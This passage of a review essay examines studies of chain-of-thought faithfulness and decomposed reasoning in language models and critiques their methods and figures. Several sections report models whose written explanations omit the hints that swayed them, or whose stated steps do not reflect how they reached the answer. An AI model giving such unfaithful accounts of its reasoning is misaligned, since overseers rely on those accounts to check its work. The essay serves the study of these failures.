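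All these tests treat it as a sign of unfaithfulness when an explanation omits a hint that influenced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava dispute this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They argue that a written chain of thought always leaves something out because it has to compress a computation spread across a whole network. An explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete but still correctly describe how the rest of the reasoning led to the answer.

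They first reproduced the usual finding. In three small models, when the hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains did not mention the hint. They then replaced each of these chains with three dots, which changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and 60% in one. So a chain that does not mention the hint can still affect the answer.

To measure how it matters, they separated the hint's two routes to the answer. Let x be the question, x_h the question with the hint, c the chain the model writes without the hint, and c_h the chain it writes with it. If p_h is the probability of the hinted answer, then, averaged over many questions,

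direct effect = p_h(x_h, c) − p_h(x, c)

indirect effect = p_h(x, c_h) − p_h(x, c)

To measure the direct effect, the experimenters keep the neutral chain and add the hint to the question. To measure the indirect effect, they remove the hint but keep the chain the model wrote when the hint was present. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three models on all three benchmarks, so these chains moved the model towards the professor's answer even without the hint.

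This is good evidence that the model did not ignore its reasoning, but it does not show that the reasoning was unbiased. We would also expect an indirect effect if the hint had distorted the steps and the steps had then determined the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava's other main argument is weaker. They sampled 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains that followed the hint would mention it. If c of the n chains that followed it do so, the chance is

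faithful@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. With the professor hint, one model's score approached 0.9 at k = 16, and the other two stayed below 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the model knew about the hint's role and often lacked the space to write it down. But the score rises with k whenever any of the chains mention the hint. A model that did so at random in 13% of its chains would also reach about 0.89 at k = 16. Someone who asks a question normally gets one explanation, and in this example it would omit the hint 87% of the time.

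They reply that random mentions should produce similar curves for every kind of hint, whereas the small models' scores stayed almost flat when the hint was a black square or hidden in metadata. A simpler reading is that these models rarely mention such hints. The measurements are also a problem, because the model that judged whether chains mentioned the hint had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the tests that replaced or unlearned the reasoning on chains that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held.

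Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but maintain that any notable amount of it is dangerous. Part of the disagreement is over definitions, because Barez and colleagues count completeness as a condition for faithfulness, while Zaman and Srivastava treat it separately. Which view is more useful depends on what the reader wants to know. If a chain omits a user's fondness for one ferry company, the omission may not matter to a reader checking whether the model used its calculation of accident rates, but that fondness may be the most important fact for predicting what the model would tell a different user.

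### How the dispute affects the decomposition results

The losses of 21.3, 29.1 and 9.2 points measure how much a suggestion reduced the accuracy of the answers. They are the same whether or not a faithful explanation has to mention the suggestion, and the loss was smallest with factored decomposition. The dispute does change the ranking of CoT and CoT decomposition.

CoT decomposition could be more faithful than CoT under Zaman and Srivastava's view. Its answers changed more often when experimenters corrupted the steps, so the subanswers probably had more effect on the final answer. If the user's suggestion distorted those subanswers, the explanation would still show the steps that led to the answer, but not why they were wrong. If a faithful explanation has to reveal the suggestion, CoT decomposition is less faithful than CoT, because it lost more accuracy when the suggestion was added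 and the researchers never saw the model mention the suggestion.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues put their measures on a common scale, averaged them, and judged CoT decomposition more faithful overall. They do not claim that any one measure matters most, so weighting them equally was a choice. For someone choosing a prompt, the separate results are more useful than the combined score. They indicate that CoT decomposition makes a model follow its written steps more closely but also leaves it more open to the user's suggestion.

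The published figures do not show whether the remaining loss with factored decomposition came from the subquestions or from recomposition. It is also unclear how large these effects would be today. Chua and Evans switched from a user's opinion to a professor's because newer models were less influenced by users, and even the professor's opinion changed DeepSeek-R1's answer in only 18.7% of the cases where the two differed. None of the hint tests on reasoning models used a decomposition prompt. If a reasoning model mentions a suggestion only in its thinking, a list of short subanswers could leave it out just as an ordinary final answer does. Experimenters would have to score the thinking and the subanswers separately to find out.

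## Whether the prompt, the model or the task decides if steps are used

Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared their prompts on a single model from 2023, so their results don't show whether other models would respond the same way. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 newer models and concluded that faithfulness is a property of the model, not the prompt. Their evidence about prompts is too limited to support that conclusion, and other experiments suggest that task difficulty matters a great deal.

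### Removing, isolating and shuffling sentences

Basu and Chakraborty asked models to think step by step about questions from up to six tasks: judging whether film reviews are positive, school mathematics (GSM8K), sorting news stories by topic, medical exams, commonsense questions and school science. They split each reply into sentences and ignored any shorter than 15 characters. They then removed one sentence at a time, gave the model the rest of its reasoning, and recorded whether the answer changed. They also showed it each sentence alone, and all the sentences in three random orders. A six-sentence reply therefore takes 15 further queries.

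Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. Sufficiency is the share of sentences that produce the original answer on their own. The score combines the two:

score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

If removing two of the six sentences changes the answer, and one sentence alone recovers it, the score is 2/6 × (1 − 1/6) = 0.28. On film reviews, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini scored 0.883 × (1 − 0.016) = 0.869, the highest in the study. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from the same company, scored 0.001 × (1 − 0.982) = 0.00002.

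| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Maths: necessity | Maths: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% | 28.4% | 70.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 96.7% | 3.6% | 93.4% |
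| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |

Shuffling the sentences changed o4-mini's answer 91% of the time on reviews and 84% on mathematics. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 0.1% and 2.5%.

The review stays in the prompt throughout these tests, even when the model sees only one sentence of its reasoning. GPT-5.4 wrote five sentences about a review that read "very, very slow". Any one of those sentences was enough for the answer "negative", but the review alone would surely have been enough too. High sufficiency on this task therefore mostly shows that a model can tell a film review's sentiment from its text.

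### Three modes, and scores too low to be guesses

To find out whether reasoning helped at all, Basu and Chakraborty also asked for the bare answer to 100 questions per model and task. They then sorted 22 pairs of models and tasks into three modes:

- **Genuine reasoning:** written reasoning adds more than 20 points of accuracy, and necessity is above 20%. They put seven pairs here, including MiniMax-M2.5 on film reviews.
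- **Scaffolding:** reasoning adds more than 20 points, but necessity is 20% or less. There were six pairs. Kimi-K2.5 got 2% of the mathematics problems right with a bare answer and 96% with reasoning, a gain of 94 points, yet its necessity was about 1%.
- **Decoration:** reasoning adds little and necessity is low. This covers the other nine pairs, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 on film reviews.

Scaffolding is the most interesting of these for decomposition, because it would mean that writing steps helps a model even though no particular step matters. Readers could then trust the answers more than the explanations. But Kimi's results are hard to believe. When asked for a bare answer on film reviews, it was right 3% of the time, and 0% with stricter format instructions, although guessing between the two possible answers would be right about half the time. Either Kimi can tell the reviews apart and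 gives the opposite answer, or the software is not finding an answer in its replies. The second seems much more likely, and it could also explain the 2% on mathematics. Given the problem and just one sentence of its reasoning, Kimi recovered its original answer 91% of the time.

The o4-mini results have the same problem. When its prompt contained a review and one sentence, the model matched its original answer 1.6% of the time, again far below chance. If the software counted missing answers as changed answers, that would lower sufficiency and raise necessity, and the best score in the study would be largely a measurement error.

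An early version of Basu and Chakraborty's own software shows how large such errors can be. It searched for the names of news categories in a fixed order, starting with "world", and so matched passing uses of the word. Claude Opus appeared to have an accuracy of 27% and a necessity of 73%, but the corrected figures were 86% and 3.5%. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar problem. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, a model's thinking mode seemed to make it commit to wrong answers less often, but 31 of the 35 replies that contained no commitment had hit the limit mid-thought. The apparent benefit disappeared at a limit of 4,096 tokens.

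The low necessity scores are safer to trust. Claude Opus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 gave their original answers in nearly every test on film reviews, so the software must have been finding those answers.

Basu and Chakraborty also showed models their own reasoning with a wrong conclusion attached and asked whether they agreed. Models with higher scores agreed somewhat more often (correlation 0.53), but with only 11 models this could be due to chance (p = 0.09). If the correlation is real, it resembles the mixed result for CoT decomposition in 2023.

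### Whether a prompt can make a model use its steps

The claim that prompts do not matter is based on two alternative prompts, which Basu and Chakraborty gave to DeepSeek-V3.2 with 100 film reviews. The first told the model to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it. The average number of steps rose from 12.3 to 17.6, but necessity rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%, so the model wrote about the importance of its steps without depending on them much more.

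The second prompt, an instruction to break down the key indicators of sentiment one by one, is closer to decomposition. Necessity rose 8.7 points, from 11.9% to 20.6%, which exceeds the 5-point limit Basu and Chakraborty had set for calling a result robust to changes of prompt. However, accuracy fell from 95% to 76%. They conclude that the prompt drew out different and less accurate reasoning that happened to depend slightly more on its steps.

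This describes the result fairly but does not support the general claim. Necessity rose by nearly three quarters when one instruction changed. Even the first prompt raised their own score, from about 0.006 to a still tiny 0.017, because sufficiency fell from 96% to 89%.

The second prompt may not have made the model more faithful. The standard prompt gave necessity figures of 14.1%, 11.9% and 10.8% in different runs on the same task, so part of the increase may be noise. Accuracy also fell, so the new prompt may have made the model less confident in its answers, in which case removing a sentence would change them more easily.

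The experiment is reasonable evidence that telling a model to justify its steps will not make it rely on them. It has little bearing on factored decomposition, because neither prompt asked for subquestions or put any of the work in a separate context. Basu and Chakraborty list their single standard prompt as a limitation and say that other prompting strategies might produce different behaviour.

Other studies find larger effects of wording. Liu and colleagues also measured what share of a model's dependence on earlier text was on steps that did not lead to the answer. When they told a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to avoid redundant reasoning, the share fell from 35.6% to 17.7% on mathematics problems and from 55.3% to 17.3% on multi-hop questions. *TRUE* (2026) compares plain CoT with Plan-and-Solve, which has the model write a plan and then carry it out. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection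 of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy was 71.5% with CoT and 70.0% with Plan-and-Solve. But among apparently correct solutions, 4.2% with CoT and 54.3% with Plan-and-Solve failed a blind execution check of their written steps. The check tests whether the steps lead to the answer, so it cannot establish that the model used them. But the comparison does show that a prompt can greatly change how well the steps support the answer while accuracy stays about the same.

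### What removing one step can miss

The redundancy objection to removing steps one at a time is that a model may rely on steps that each test as unnecessary. Suppose a model compares the two ferry companies and writes: "Alder has two accidents per 100,000 crossings. Birch has one. Alder's rate is therefore twice Birch's. Birch is safer." The remaining sentences are enough to reach the same answer if any one is removed. Each sentence therefore scores zero on necessity, although the model may have relied entirely on the calculation.

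Basu and Chakraborty try to rule out redundancy as an explanation for low necessity. They argue that if a model has k independent routes to its answer, removing one sentence can disrupt at most one of them, so necessity can be at most 1/k. From GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1%, they infer at least 1,000 routes, which would be absurd for a film review.

This result does not follow from the bound. If 0.001 is at most 1/k, then k is at most 1,000, and it could be 2. Two complete routes to the answer are enough to bring necessity to zero, because removing a sentence from one leaves the other intact. GPT-5.4 may well have ignored its reasoning on film reviews, but the bound cannot rule out that it used redundant reasoning.

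One solution is to remove steps cumulatively. Chowdhury and Manocha (2026), in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, repeatedly removed the step that seemed to matter least, provided the answer stayed the same, until no more steps could be removed. On average across four models and six benchmarks, 46% of the steps could be removed. The rest formed a core in which, by design, every step was necessary, even if some had looked dispensable in the full chain. The cores kept the original answer in 86% of cases, which is puzzling because the procedure should stop before the answer changes. Removing 40% of the steps at random preserved the answer only 57% of the time, compared with 84% for their method at the same length.

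The prompt affected the share of steps that could be removed. With a standard prompt, models wrote 9.8 steps, of which 46% were removable. A plan-then-solve prompt produced 10.6 steps with 43% removable, and a request for concise reasoning produced 6.4 with 32% removable. That leaves about 5.3, 6.0 and 4.4 steps that could not be removed, so the concise prompt mainly cut removable steps. This is a problem for tests that compare formats by removing single steps. A list of short subanswers may state each fact only once, so it could score higher than a wordy chain on such a test even if the model relied on both equally.

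Removing single steps from a model's solution can also give very different results in different studies. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, did this with correct solutions by reasoning models. None of the 698 steps they tested from DeepSeek-R1's solutions to GSM8K problems was necessary. For a 7-billion-parameter model that learned from R1's output, 4.4% were. Basu and Chakraborty report that 91% and 93% of steps were necessary on the same benchmark for two larger models that also learned from R1.

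The studies divided the text differently, and only Zhai and colleagues restricted the test to correct solutions. Reasoning models also repeat themselves. For one algebra problem, R1's first step contained enough to answer it, but R1 wrote 85 more steps that repeatedly reached the same conclusion and discussed which kind of logarithm the question meant. Removing any one of those steps could hardly change the answer. Even so, a gap between 0% and more than 90% suggests that measured necessity depends on the test procedure at least as much as on the model.

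A model's answer can depend largely on the last line of the chain. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) put errors into the last third of GSM8K solutions that ended with a statement such as "The answer is 24", and a small Qwen model's accuracy fell by 76 points. When Garcia first deleted just the answer statement, the same kind of error lowered accuracy by 4 points. In another test, Garcia put a wrong answer after correct reasoning. Accuracy fell to zero or near zero for models with about 7 billion parameters, but a model with 32 billion followed the wrong answer only about 1% of the time. A test on a smaller model may therefore mainly detect where the chain states its answer.

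Garcia recommends first checking whether a chain of thought makes the model more accurate than the question alone. Film reviews fail this check, because Claude Opus was about 5 points more accurate on them without written reasoning.

### How far errors carry on easy and hard tasks

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there. The model therefore never had to answer from a damaged but complete chain. An error counted as carried through if the final answer was wrong. The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and produced 21,238 continuations. The table shows how often errors carried through, with each model's ordinary accuracy in brackets.

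| Model | GSM8K | MMLU (exam questions) | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For Gemma and Llama, errors carried through more often on the tasks that were harder for them. But the kind of error also differed between benchmarks. Jia and Mu changed a number or an arithmetic operation on GSM8K, and inserted false statements on the other two, such as one that ruled out the correct choice. Perhaps Gemma was simply less likely to be misled by wrong numbers than by false statements.

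To separate the two explanations, they added false statements to GSM8K solutions and wrong numbers to a harder arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard.

| Type of error | GSM8K | Harder arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both types of error carried through more often on the harder task, by 60.6 points for numerical errors and 12.1 for false statements. On GSM8K, the type of error made almost no difference. Jia and Mu ran a regression on all 28,584 continuations and attributed 98.8% of the explained variation to task difficulty and 0.8% to the type of error.

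The four results in the table look more mixed than that. On the harder arithmetic, changing the type of error shifted the rate by 46 points. Numerical errors also had little effect in two other tasks from the same collection, with rates of 18.9% for evaluating logical expressions and 16.2% for counting objects. Jia and Mu suggest that a wrong number matters only when the model is doing arithmetic with it. So a difficult task makes a model depend more on its text, but mainly on the parts it needs for the next step.

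The best evidence for the effect of difficulty comes from comparing subjects within MMLU, where all the questions have four choices and the types of error were the same. Errors carried through to the answer in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts. The size of the error made little difference, since adding 1 to a number had almost the same effect as doubling it.

The figure for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high, because the software sometimes marked correct answers as wrong when they were words or letters. Two people checked a random sample of continuations and found that errors had carried through in 24% of those from BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 44% under the original labels. They found rates of 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K, so the order of the benchmarks stayed the same.

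When an error did not carry through, the automatic judge could not reliably distinguish cases where the model corrected it openly from cases where the model ignored it. Depending on its instructions, the judge classed between 4% and 89% of the same continuations as silently ignoring the error.

Jia and Mu say that they measure whether the text constrains the answer, not whether it describes the computation inside the network. Still, their results fit the pattern from 2023, when answers depended most on written steps in benchmarks where the model did badly without them.

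The structure of a task can affect whether steps are used, apart from its difficulty. Basu and Chakraborty wrote 100 film reviews with a single clear cue and 100 with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. Necessity was higher with conflicting cues, rising from 3% to 35% for Claude Opus and from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2. When cues conflict, removing a sentence can change which side seems stronger. Decomposing a question should improve faithfulness more when its parts have to be weighed against each other than when one part is enough to answer it.

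### What reasoning training changes

Basu and Chakraborty consider reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks the best predictor of faithfulness in their sample. Their clearest examples are o4-mini, whose results may be a measurement error, and the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which learned by imitating R1's output. They count Grok-4's reasoning mode as a model without such training because its necessity was low, which makes the argument partly circular. Its developer, xAI, has not said how it trained the model. They also place Nemotron-Ultra outside the group trained with reinforcement learning, yet its necessity on mathematics was 88.7%.

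There is even a theoretical reason to expect the opposite. Zhai and colleagues model reasoning as a series of attempts, each with some chance of progress. They prove that if training rewards only a correct final answer, no strategy with a finite expected length is optimal, because another attempt can help and is not penalized. In practice, the context limit stops the model, but such training should still encourage long, repetitive chains in which few individual steps are necessary.

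In Jia and Mu's experiments, errors carried through to the answer less often in DeepSeek-R1-Distill than in the two ordinary models. This does not necessarily mean that it ignored its text more often, because it may have repaired some of the errors in writing, as GPT-4 often did. Jia and Mu also put the errors into the reply that follows the model's thinking, so if the thinking was still in the context, the model could have taken the answer from there. Reasoning training clearly changes how a model reacts when someone damages its text, but these experiments do not establish whether it makes the undamaged text a more faithful explanation.

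### No repetition of the factored comparison

Searches of papers from 2025 and 2026 found none that repeated the comparison of CoT, CoT decomposition and factored decomposition on newer models. The closest study, by Madhwal and colleagues, compared shared and separate contexts but did not test whether answers depended on the written steps. In a side experiment, they had Qwen2.5-72B write its own decompositions and inspected 120 of them. They concluded that the strongest models could probably manage without hand-checked decompositions, but that weaker models were less dependable. Repeating the three-way comparison with the model writing its own subquestions therefore looks feasible.

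The experimenters would need to report how often each model answers correctly from the question alone, and they would need to avoid counting an empty reply as a changed answer. Removing groups of subanswers as well as single ones would reduce the problem of redundancy. They would probably also need harder questions than those used in 2023, because a new model may be able to answer many of those directly.

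## Whether the answers to the parts agree with the answer to the whole

Tests that delete or corrupt written steps only work if the model has written some. A simpler test is to ask a model a whole question, ask it the parts separately, and check whether the answers are consistent. They should be if the model reaches its answer to the whole through those parts. In practice, a model can answer every part correctly and still get the whole question wrong. It can also get the whole question right despite missing a part.

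### Right parts, wrong whole

Naming the capital of Hamlet's country takes two facts. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a test of three models, each with one to two billion parameters, on 20 two-step questions like this. The models got nearly every step right when asked it separately, but only 11 or 12 of the 20 full questions as first phrased. A typical mistake was to stop after the first step and answer "Denmark".

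The compositionality gap measures how often a model knows the parts but misses the whole:

gap = (questions with all parts right and the whole wrong) / (questions with all parts right)

If a model answers every part of 80 questions correctly but gets the full question wrong for 20 of them, its compositionality gap is 25%. Press and colleagues introduced this measure in 2022, in the same paper as Self-Ask. They found that GPT-3 models often failed to combine facts they could recall separately.

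Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap in newer models. They showed a model ten worked examples of a task and then a new input. In one task, the input is a song and the answer is its artist's birth year, so "Heartbreak Hotel" leads to Elvis Presley and then to 1935. The figures below combine four tasks with 100 questions each.

| Models compared | Gap in the first | Gap in the second |
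|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning model, R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

The gap shrank as models got larger, but by less and less. Some of the failures may come from the prompt, which showed only inputs and outputs, so the model had to infer that it should go from a song to a birth year. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster with model size, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model came much closer to closing it.

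Another possibility is that the models do not know the parts as well as they seem to. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, point out that a model may answer a subquestion correctly once but not reliably. They counted a question only if the model correctly answered each subquestion and every rewording of each fact. This excluded 15% to 44% of the cases that the usual measure would count, but it lowered the gap by only 2.5 to 9.8 points, so unreliable knowledge explains only a small part of the gap. When the models could use CoT, they correctly answered 70% to 75% of the questions they had still failed.

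Even stronger models sometimes answer every part of a harder question correctly but get the whole wrong. In *Omanic*, Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote four-part questions and tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on them. One question asks which political party in the home country of the writer of *Candida* was founded N years before 1968, where N is the number of possible three-member committees in a group of seven. The answers to the parts are Bernard Shaw, Ireland, 35 and Fine Gael. When models got all four parts right, they chose the right answer to the whole only about 60% of the time without written reasoning. CoT raised accuracy by 21.9 percentage points in these cases and by almost nothing when three of the parts were wrong. Every part had four answer choices, so some of the correct parts must have been lucky guesses, and the real gap between the parts and the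 whole is probably a little smaller.

Because of this gap, subanswers that a model gives separately from its answer may not explain that answer. A model that answers "Denmark" may, when asked for the parts, correctly reply that Hamlet's country is Denmark and that its capital is Copenhagen. Those replies show how to answer the question, but they cannot fully account for the answer the model gave. Writing the steps before the answer closes much of the gap, which suggests that the model does use them when it could not otherwise combine the facts.

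### Right whole, wrong part

Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) found the reverse case before anyone was prompting models to decompose questions. They tested whether three systems trained to answer multi-hop questions from HotpotQA could also answer the parts. They took 1,000 two-step questions from the dataset, generated two subquestions for each, and had people check them. For each question, the systems could consult ten paragraphs, two of which contained the necessary facts. The table shows the percentage of questions with each combination of right and wrong answers, counting near matches to the expected answer as correct.

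| Whole question | First part | Second part | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 36.3 | 47.4 | 40.9 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 11.9 | 8.5 | 6.1 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 16.4 | 17.2 | 16.5 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6.5 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 12.1 | 11.1 | 15.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 3.1 | 1.9 | 5.6 |
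| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 9.5 | 6.0 | 7.8 |

Under the looser scoring, the systems got at least one part wrong in 38% to 49% of the whole questions they answered correctly. The higher figures that Tang and colleagues highlight, 49.8% to 60.4%, require an exact match, which marks "1986 to 2013" as wrong if the expected answer is "from 1986 to 2013". Even DecompRC, which is designed to answer questions by splitting them up, often missed a part. The compositionality gap was 8% to 10% under the looser scoring, so these systems were much more likely to get the whole right with a wrong part than to miss it with both parts right.

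Most often, the first part was wrong and the second right. For example, the system was asked in what year Guns N' Roses did a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. It correctly answered 1999, but when asked which film this was, it named *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*. Tang and colleagues think it found the year by matching the words "Guns N' Roses" to nearby text, without identifying the film.

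But a wrong subanswer doesn't prove that the model skipped the step. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) tested Gemma-3-27B on the same questions, after removing any that models could answer from only one of the two documents. When everything was in English, the model answered at least one part wrong in 12% of the cases where it answered the whole question correctly. When the question was in Chinese and at least one document was in another language, it answered only the first part wrong in 33% of such cases.

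Meng and colleagues then removed words from the documents and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Even when the model got the first subquestion wrong, the document containing the correct answer to that subquestion accounted for at least a third of the combined effect of the two documents. In most of these cases, its share was larger than when the model had answered everything correctly. The model seems to have used information that it could not state in its subanswer. The subanswer was still a bad explanation, because it named something other than what the model had used.

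The same study examined cases where the model answered both subquestions correctly but the whole question incorrectly. Giving the model the subquestions and its own subanswers raised the average overlap with the expected answer from 7.16% to 39.77%. That is a large improvement, but still a low score for a prompt that contained the correct subanswers. Some of the shortfall may be due to wording or to answers in the wrong language, but the result still suggests that a model can fail to reach the right answer even when it is given the right steps.

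### The final answer inside the first subanswer

An explanation can also agree with the final answer because the model gave that answer too early. *Chain-of-Questions Training with Latent Answers for Robust Multistep Question Answering* (Zhu, Thomason and Jia, 2023) trained small models to write subquestions and subanswers. One question was "Which airline partners with Gogo Inflight Internet and opened in 1984?" The accompanying text mentions 17 airlines that partner with Gogo. The model's first subquestion was only about which airline partners with Gogo, but its subanswer was "Virgin Atlantic", the answer to the whole question. The next subquestion was about Virgin Atlantic opening in 1984, and the subanswer was "Virgin Atlantic" again.

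Nothing in the first subquestion identifies Virgin Atlantic. The model could pick it because the original question, with its date, was in the context. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model was taking a shortcut, since a final answer produced early is easy to repeat at the end. Their training method may have encouraged this. They had no correct subanswers to train on, so they favoured subanswers that helped the model reach the right final answer, whether or not they answered their own subquestions.

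This is one example, and the paper does not report how often this happens. It would be hard to catch with the usual tests, because the final answer matches the subanswers, and changing "Virgin Atlantic" in the first one might well change the final answer too. The explanation reads as if the model narrowed the field step by step, but the model had apparently settled on an airline at the start. Factored decomposition should make this harder, because the model would answer the first subquestion in a fresh context that does not mention 1984.

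In other cases, the subanswers did seem to guide the model. On a version of HotpotQA with misleading paragraphs added, the model identified the sentences needed for the answer 75.6% of the time before writing a subanswer and 83.2% of the time afterwards.

### One plan carried out in different ways

The comparisons so far require someone to know the right answers. In *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023) proposed a measure of agreement that can be used without them. They replaced the intermediate steps of a problem with the model's own answers to those steps and checked whether the model's final answer stayed the same. Several GPT-3 and GPT-4 models did poorly on this test.

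Madhwal and colleagues compared answers on a larger scale, using their nine models and hand-checked decompositions of 1,433 questions from six datasets. One of the questions is "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital city?" The plan has three steps:

1. Which countries were the founding members?
2. What are the capitals of [answer 1]?
3. Which of [answer 2] is furthest north?

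The model answers the question directly, seeing only the question. It also answers by following the plan, once in a single context and once in separate contexts. With separate contexts, the software pastes the countries into the prompt that asks for the capitals, and the capitals into the next prompt. The published prompts also include a final stage that resembles recomposition.

If the founding members are the usual six, the capitals are Brussels, Paris, Berlin, Rome, Luxembourg and Amsterdam. Berlin is slightly further north than Amsterdam, so the answer is Germany. But the question asks for a country, and the plan ends with a city. Madhwal and colleagues say that correct subanswers must lead to the same final answer as the original question, yet their own illustration omits the step from the city to its country. A model that answered "Germany" directly and "Berlin" through the plan would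 have the facts right both times, but a strict judge could record a disagreement.

The next table shows how many points of accuracy the plan added to the direct answer, first with one context and then with separate contexts.

| Model | Bamboogle | HotpotQA | FRAMES | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | +26.8 / +29.3 | +1.2 / +1.2 | +11.9 / +11.6 | +2.8 / +3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +26.8 / +22.8 | +4.6 / +1.5 | +12.6 / +14.0 | +9.6 / +6.7 |
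| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.6 / +1.5 | −0.1 / −4.3 | +0.3 / −6.8 | +5.0 / −2.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | +3.2 / +2.4 | −1.2 / −3.0 | −0.3 / −6.5 | +0.4 / −7.8 |

Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models no longer need a plan because they have internalised the reasoning. For GPT-5.1, at least, there is a simpler explanation. The experimenters set its reasoning effort to "medium" throughout, so it could do hidden reasoning before giving its "direct" answer. The experiment therefore compared hidden reasoning alone with hidden reasoning plus a plan, and it cannot show that GPT-5.1 combines facts well without writing anything down.

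Two methods can also have similar accuracy but give different answers to many questions. On MuSiQue, GPT-5.1 was only 0.4 points more accurate with the plan in one context than without it, but the two answers differed on 35.1% of the questions.

A sound plan does not guarantee sound subanswers. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, gave models checked subquestions from MuSiQue along with the relevant paragraphs. GPT-5 scored 0.981 out of 1 for identifying which steps depended on which, but only 0.468 for its subanswers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.991 and 0.697. The subanswer score counts shared words, so correct answers with unexpected wording can score lower. Even so, readers have more reason to doubt the subanswers than the links between steps.

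In some disagreements, too, the model answered the whole question correctly but got a part wrong. When Gemini 2.5 Pro answered directly, it gave the correct birth date for Larry Elmore, the artist who painted the cover of *The Savage Frontier*. When it followed the plan, it named a different artist, Keith Parkinson, and gave a birth date for him. The steps explain the second answer well but cannot explain the first. Madhwal and colleagues take such cases as a sign that the direct answer came from a shortcut, though the model might instead recall the artist unreliably.

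### Declining to answer when the answers disagree

The disagreements turn out to be useful for finding errors. Madhwal and colleagues measure this with what they call the reliability multiplier:

multiplier = (direct answers that are right and agree with the plan's answer) / (direct answers that are right and disagree with it)

On MuSiQue, 53.9% of GPT-5.1's direct answers were right. With the one-context version, these right answers agreed with the plan's answer 5.3 times as often as they disagreed, so about 45.3% of all direct answers were right and agreed, and 8.6% were right and disagreed. The two answers agreed on 64.9% of the questions, so the direct answer was right about 70% of the time when they agreed and 24% of the time when they did not.

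The multiplier is above 50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Mintaka, a dataset on which it does well, and often near 1 for the smallest models. Madhwal and colleagues conclude that agreement becomes a better signal as models improve. But the multiplier also rises when a model's answers agree more often for any reason. If agreement had nothing to do with accuracy, the multiplier would be the number of agreements divided by the number of disagreements, which is 13.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Mintaka and 0.3 for Mistral 7B on Bamboogle. The actual figures, 50.2 and 1.3, are 3.6 and 4.4 times as high, so by this standard agreement was at least as informative for Mistral 7B.

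Madhwal and colleagues turned the signal into a rule that the model should answer "I don't know" if the direct answer and the plan's answer differ in meaning. They compared it with two methods that need less computation. One asks the model whether it is sure of its answer. The other allows the model to answer "I don't know" from the start and shows it 15 examples, four of which have that answer. A further method combines the rule with the first method and declines to answer if the two answers differ or the model responds that it is unsure.

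The AUROC scores below measure how well each method separates wrong direct answers from right ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Model and dataset | "Are you sure?" | May say "I don't know" | Disagreement, one context | Disagreement, separate contexts | One context plus "Are you sure?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, Bamboogle | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
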